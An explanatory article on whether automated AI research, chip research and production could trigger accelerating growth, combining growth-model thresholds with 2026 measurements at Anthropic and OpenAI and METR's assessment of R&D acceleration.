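The full model adds money. The amount of AI labour depends on how efficient the software is, how powerful the chips are and how many of them companies can afford. AI does a share of the tasks in four sectors: fS in software research, fH in chip research, fA in research on all other technology, and fY in the production of goods and services. Growth explodes if

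fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

βA is the rate at which ideas get harder to find in research on all other technology, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, about a third. The formula sets λ to 1, so 1/β equals r.

Each term is the percentage of extra AI labour that eventually results from 1% more AI labour. If AI does 20% of chip research, 1% more AI labour adds 0.2% to the research effort. With a βH of 0.2, that extra effort supports 1% better chips, which are equivalent to another 1% of AI labour, so this loop just sustains itself. In the production term, AI workers raise output, and firms spend part of the increase on more machines, including chips. In the last term, better technology raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. The factor 1/(1 − α), about 1.5, adds up these rounds.

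Davidson and colleagues' central values are 1 for βS, 0.2 for βH and 3.1 for βA. The last two come from measurements by Bloom and colleagues. If AI does every task in every sector, the four terms are 1, 1, 5 and about 0.5, which add up to 7.5. If it does a share f of the tasks in each sector, the total is 7.5f, which passes 1 when f is about 13%.

| Where AI does some of the work | Total if it does all of the work | Share of tasks needed to reach 1 |
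|---|---|---|
| All four sectors | 7.5 | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
| Production and other research | 1.5 | 67% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100% |

With these values, software research alone only reaches the threshold, even with full automation. It would sustain exponential growth, and any contribution from another loop would make growth faster than exponential.

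The percentages are low mostly because the returns to chip research are high. In *Discussion of "Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?"*, a comment on an earlier draft, Luk (2025) calculated that the 13% would rise to about 22% if those returns were 2 instead of 5. Halving the returns to software research, which are disputed, raises the 13% to only about 14%.

### A singularity within six years

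In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in the other three sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. In the formula, software contributes 1, chips 0.25, production 0.05 and other research 0.02, for a total of 1.32. The small amount of automation in the other sectors adds enough to keep growth accelerating even if the returns to software research are only 0.7.

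Linked loops could also loosen the limit that computing power places on software research. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and computing power has the weight Ho and Whitfill give it, the software loop has a strength of only 0.67 on a fixed stock of chips. Adding 0.32 from the other sectors brings the total to 0.99, just below the threshold. But this sum leaves out part of the benefit of better and more plentiful chips, which would run both more experiments and more automated researchers. Including both effects in a matrix like Burtsev's gives a combined strength of about 1.3. With Ho and Whitfill's lower figure for r, 0.96, the combined strength is about 0.9 and growth slows. Linking the loops helps a great deal, but very weak returns to software research could still stop the acceleration.

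The six-year date is less convincing than the threshold, because the simulation leaves out construction delays. A new chip factory takes four to five years to build, so the simulation's six years leave time to build one at most. New chip designs that existing factories can make could arrive sooner. Until better chips arrived, software research would rely mainly on its own feedback loop, which is only at the threshold.

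Ord regards such models as something of a lower bound on the feedback, because they include only efficiency gains. AI could also research how to make itself more intelligent.

### Whether chip research would pay off as well

The chip value comes from about four decades in which chipmakers increased their research effort gradually, so each generation of researchers could build on the last. AI might increase research effort by as much in a few years, with far more duplicated work and waiting for test results. That would lower λ and therefore the returns.

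Other industries may also deserve some of the credit for progress in chips. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek accept returns of about 5 only if chipmakers did not benefit from other industries' discoveries. If better lasers, chemicals and software contributed much of the progress, chip research alone would achieve less. The network could still deliver those discoveries, but only if AI also sped up research in the other industries.

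Forethought adjusts the same figure several times. It first lowers the returns from 5 to 3 because it assumes that human thinking accounts for 60% of the inputs to chip research. It then roughly doubles them, because better chips let developers train more capable models as well as run more copies. Finally, it reduces them to about 4 because the easiest improvements are running out, and considers a further cut because current chips are approaching physical limits.

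A constant β cannot represent such limits, which could weaken the loops together. If βH rose from 0.2 to 1, the chips' contribution in the six-year simulation would fall from 0.25 to 0.05, leaving a total of 1.12. If βS then rose from 1 to 1.2, the total would drop to 0.96 and growth would stop accelerating.

### Research paid for by growing output

More output can pay for more research even if ideas become much harder to find. Trammell and Korinek set out the loop in two equations, with Y for output, K for capital, A for technology and g_A for the growth rate of technology:

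Y ∝ AK^α

g_A ∝ A^(−β)K^ξ

The exponent ξ (the Greek letter xi) measures how much more capital, such as chips that run automated researchers, speeds up research. If people invest a constant share of output, capital grows in proportion to output, and the first equation implies that K rises as A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the second shows that growth accelerates if

ξ/(1 − α) > β

Suppose machines do all research, so ξ is 1, but people still do much of the production work, so α stays at a third. The left side is then 1.5, far below the economy-wide β of 3.1. If machines also take over enough production to raise α to 0.7, the left side becomes 3.3 and growth accelerates. Diminishing returns are still as steep, but much more of each gain in output now goes back into the loop.

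Natural resources could eventually hold growth back more strongly, but Trammell and Korinek expect a long period of acceleration first. They put resources' share of output below 5%, so full automation could raise α to about 0.95, and ξ would then only have to exceed 0.16. People also use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

They are less certain that automating research alone would be enough. But it could bring a temporary burst, and the extra research could produce the robots needed to automate production. They estimate that if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, which is about the number of human researchers in the world. The United States spent less than 2% of its output on information-processing equipment, so it could afford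 many more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues note that the same loop can run through one company's revenue and the money it raises from investors, so at first the money doesn't have to come from the whole economy. Investors can pay for growth before AI has raised output, but eventually they will want evidence that it has. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

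Very fast progress could also discourage investment. A company that develops a better product profits from it until a rival offers something better. If rivals took a month instead of several years, few discoveries would repay their cost. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which this prevents an explosion even though the technology would allow one. More output doesn't remove this obstacle, and faster innovation makes it worse. A government could still pay for the research, or a company could keep its discoveries secret and use them for its own next round of research.

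### The race between automation and bottlenecks

The 13% threshold assumes that plenty of one task can make up for too little of another. If AI does 13% of research tasks and AI labour grows a thousandfold, research effort rises 2.5-fold and can keep rising without limit. If the tasks are weak links with a σ of 0.5, unlimited AI labour raises research effort by only 15%. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

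In Trammell and Korinek's version of the weak-link model, people become the bottleneck when machines' share of the workforce exceeds the share of tasks they can do, assuming that all tasks matter equally and that people and machines are equally productive. If machines can do 90% of tasks and make up 80% of the workforce, some people are still doing tasks that machines could do, so one more machine frees a person for the tasks that only people can do. If machines instead make up 99% of the workforce, every person is already doing those tasks, and extra machines help much less.

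An AI company would probably reach that point quickly. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI matches human experts at a similar running cost. With 2 million AI researchers and 4,000 people, people would remain the bottleneck until AI could do 99.8% of the tasks.

Research could still accelerate before then if the number of human tasks kept shrinking. When σ is 0.5, halving that number quadruples research effort, because each remaining task gets twice as many people and there are half as many slow tasks. For growth to accelerate, research effort has to double more than 1/r times for each doubling of the technology. The table shows what share of the remaining human tasks AI has to take over during each doubling, using Forethought's estimates of r and treating each loop separately.

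| | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research (r = 1.2) | 37% | 33% | 25% |
| Chip research (r = 4) | 13% | 11% | 8% |

If software efficiency triples every year and σ is 0.3, AI has to take over almost half of the remaining human work in software research each year, compared with 1.7% in Jones and Tonetti's slow-growth simulation. That share would have to rise as growth accelerated. In chip research, taking over about 6% of the remaining work a year would be enough if chips keep doubling in performance every two years.

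Those required rates would be lower if the loops reinforced one another. But Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

### How likely each loop is to accelerate

Forethought's rough estimates from March 2025 cover three loops. In the software loop, AI writes better algorithms. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and the machines that make them. In the chip production loop, robots build more chip factories. The estimates assume that AI and robots have already automated this work.

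| Loops that AI has automated | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software only | about 50% |
| Chip technology only | about 65% |
| Chip production only | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

Production has the highest chance because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. r is therefore 1 without any improvement in technology, and slightly better robots would raise it above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower r, although historically innovation has more than made up for such shortages.

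Forethought adds the values of r for the loops involved, much as Davidson and colleagues add the terms in their formula. If the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be 82.5% for software and chip technology and 96.5% for all three. Even with the values added, Forethought's combined probabilities are lower than these, because the same problem could weaken every loop. For example, if greater intelligence helped little with research because experiments or physical processes limited its speed, software, chips and robots would all improve more slowly.

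These probabilities also leave out regulation and any decision to slow down, so Forethought thinks the true chance of acceleration is lower. The loop most likely to accelerate, chip production, is also the slowest, and it cannot start until robots can build chip factories.

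## What measurements inside AI companies show

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much AI models help their staff build better models. Most of these figures measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of work by agents. Whether this feedback loop can keep progress accelerating depends on how much a better model speeds up research on its successor, which is much harder to measure.

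### Code, agents and experiments

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, AI wrote a few percent of the code the company added to its main codebase. By May 2026 the share had passed 80%, and Anthropic thinks the true figure is higher because its count misses some of Claude's work. This share doesn't measure productivity, since a company could let AI write all its code and still produce no more than before.

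The eightfold rise in code per engineer, which had been flat from 2021 to 2024, is more informative, even if it overstates the gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents must have more than doubled each Anthropic researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In a simple version of the argument, coding has a weight w in research and everything else is held fixed. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8^w, which is 2 if w is a third and about 2.8 if w is a half.

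Others at METR disagree. One reply to Kwa's post is that a team could test far more ideas in code and still find good ones only about as often as before. When code is easier to write, people also use it for different things. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but without Claude the company would probably not have made most of them, so they didn't save it four years of work.

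OpenAI's best-known figure is that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding models rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. OpenAI did not publish the starting point, so the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that the research staff worked, up from less than one before June. It also reports that the median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Willison (2026) guesses that spending jumped in late July because staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

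These figures all measure what OpenAI puts into research. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company had much more computing power to run them on. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

### Tests of research ability

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026 Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gains depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants had already spent almost two years on the code, the best agent METR tested gained only about 1.5%.

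Agents have also done more open-ended research. Anthropic asked some of them to find a way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

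Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

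Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models did better than the researcher only about 20% of the time. If, hypothetically, researchers chose badly in a quarter of all decisions, a model with these scores would beat them about 31% of the time. The test is good evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, but researchers still seem to have better judgement overall.

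OpenAI's records also show that people still direct the work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning. The company says it has met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under supervision, and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

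### How much people think AI helps them

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller. METR (2026) had objected to an earlier staff survey in one of the company's risk reports because it was small and its questions were coarse and poorly framed.

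METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. It asked how much more value they created with AI, because a question about speed can mislead. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display in minutes when it would once have taken days, but the display was never worth that much time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the answers implied that workers created 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI.

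People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The result is out of date because the tools are now much better, but it is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

METR (2026) updated the trial in February 2026, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were too imprecise to rule out a slowdown. They probably also understate the benefit, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR plans shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay to reduce this problem.

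### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to test whether the loop sustains itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. If e is the proportional increase in research effort that one more point on the index brings, then multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives the condition

r × e × 6.5 > 1

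The economists set r, the returns to research, to 1. The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power. Training with 1% more computing power raises the score by about 0.065 points, and doubling it adds about 4.5 points. The economists assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power.

The loop therefore sustains an acceleration if e is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Gaining one point requires algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient, and with r at 1, research effort must grow by the same percentage to keep progress from slowing. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research effort by more than about 15%.

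To estimate e, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If staff have since become four times as productive, the average gain per point is

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. The strength of the loop is then about 0.56, a little over half of what it needs. To reach 1, staff would have had to become almost 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

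The result depends on r as much as on the survey. If r is instead 2.1, as Ho's guess about algorithmic efficiency implies, the threshold falls to about 7%.

| Rise in productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop if r is 1 | If r is 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| 8 times | 13% | 0.84 | 1.8 |

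The fourfold gain that staff reported would be enough if r is 2.1, but if r is 1, even an eightfold gain, equal to the rise in code per engineer, would not be. In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

### Why the true figure may be higher or lower

The fourfold figure is probably too high even if staff judged their own work correctly, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If staff account for a third of research inputs, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, making them four times as productive raises research effort only about 1.6-fold. The gain per point then falls to 3%, and the loop's strength is 0.19 if r is 1 and 0.39 if r is 2.1.

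Staff were also judging a different model, Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap is between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.8. This mismatch matters less, because a fourfold gain would reach the 15% threshold only if the gap were nine points or fewer.

However, the 9% is an average, and the newest models may help much more. Suppose, as an invented example, that staff became 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points and four times as productive over all 16. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last six points would have raised productivity by about 16%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, and they point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

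The economists also suggest a way to estimate e without relying on people's own reports of their productivity. Let S be the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents, and let γ be the percentage increase in the number of agents that would be worth as much as one more point of capability. Then e = γS. Existing estimates put γ between 15% and 30%, so the loop would reach the threshold only if agents took up at least half of all research spending. If a company spent equal amounts on agents and staff, and twice that amount on experiments, S would be a quarter and e would be between 4% and 7.5%. But the estimates of γ rest partly on a study from 2023, when models could not do most research tasks. A model that can do a new kind of task may be worth far more than extra copies of the old one.

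Nobody outside the companies knows S, which also affects r. Suppose agents take up 5% of research spending and their use keeps growing 100-fold every six months. Research effort then grows about 4.5-fold a year instead of the threefold the economists assume. Unless algorithms have also begun to improve faster, r falls to about 0.73 and the threshold rises to 21%. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out of their calibration because they do not know the spending shares.

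Even a precise estimate would describe the loop only as it is now, since, as Ord points out, its elasticities can change.

### Whether models are improving faster

If AI is speeding up research, models should be improving faster, and public measures show that they are. According to Anthropic, the length of tasks that models can complete on their own now doubles about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. But larger training runs or a new training method could also cause faster progress.

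To look for the cause inside Anthropic, a small METR team interviewed about 15 employees from August to October 2026 and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's own version of the capability index. Other ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

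*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The team tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, and AI multiplies that pace by about 1.7. This effect is large but much smaller than the fourfold gain that staff reported for their own work.

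Doubling the pace at which the index rises would require remarkable progress in software. Suppose training compute quadruples each year and algorithmic efficiency used to triple, so their product grew twelvefold a year. The index rises roughly with the logarithm of this product, so doubling its pace would require the product to grow 144-fold a year. If compute still only quadruples, efficiency would have to grow 36-fold. A pace 1.4 times the old one would require efficiency to grow about eightfold, which is more plausible.

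A doubling could also occur with a loop that cannot sustain itself. Anthropic's staff and computing power kept growing, and a loop with a strength of 0.56 would eventually multiply the effect of such outside inputs by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. Progress could therefore double in speed and still slow down if the company stopped hiring and buying chips.

The acceleration may also have less to do with AI's help than METR thinks. In a comment on the METR findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, nostalgebraist compares Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced models that reason step by step. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration only in late 2025, and neither company has sped up a second time. Anthropic may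 therefore have received the same one-time boost from training models to reason, but later.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. After a one-time boost, progress would continue at its new pace, whereas a strengthening loop would speed it up further. Results from 2027 should help to tell these two explanations apart.

For now, much of the evidence is private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace, could explain the data from public models alone. Adding more unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. Anthropic also removed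 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

The removals affect how readers interpret the results. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In a confidential version, which METR read, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

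### The missing measurements

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could publish to narrow the estimate. Companies could release several of these figures without revealing much about how they train their models.

| What companies could publish | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train each model since 2024 | How fast algorithms improve, and so r |
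| Research spending on staff, experiments and running agents, year by year | How fast research effort grows, and the share S |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | How much human labour goes into research |
| Gains from the same new algorithm in small and large training runs | Whether the figure of 6.5 applies to algorithms as well as computing power |
| The share of technical advances that AI produced | How much agents contribute beyond writing code |
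| Results per dollar from agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems | How soon spending more on agents stops helping |

The most useful missing number is e, which a company could measure with a randomised trial. It could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same computing budget, and compare how much each team improves a training method over several months. This would avoid a problem in METR's trials, because few researchers would refuse to work with a model a few months old. The difference between models one point apart might be too small to detect, so the company would have to compare models several points apart or use many teams. Repeating the trial with each new generation would show whether e is rising towards the threshold.
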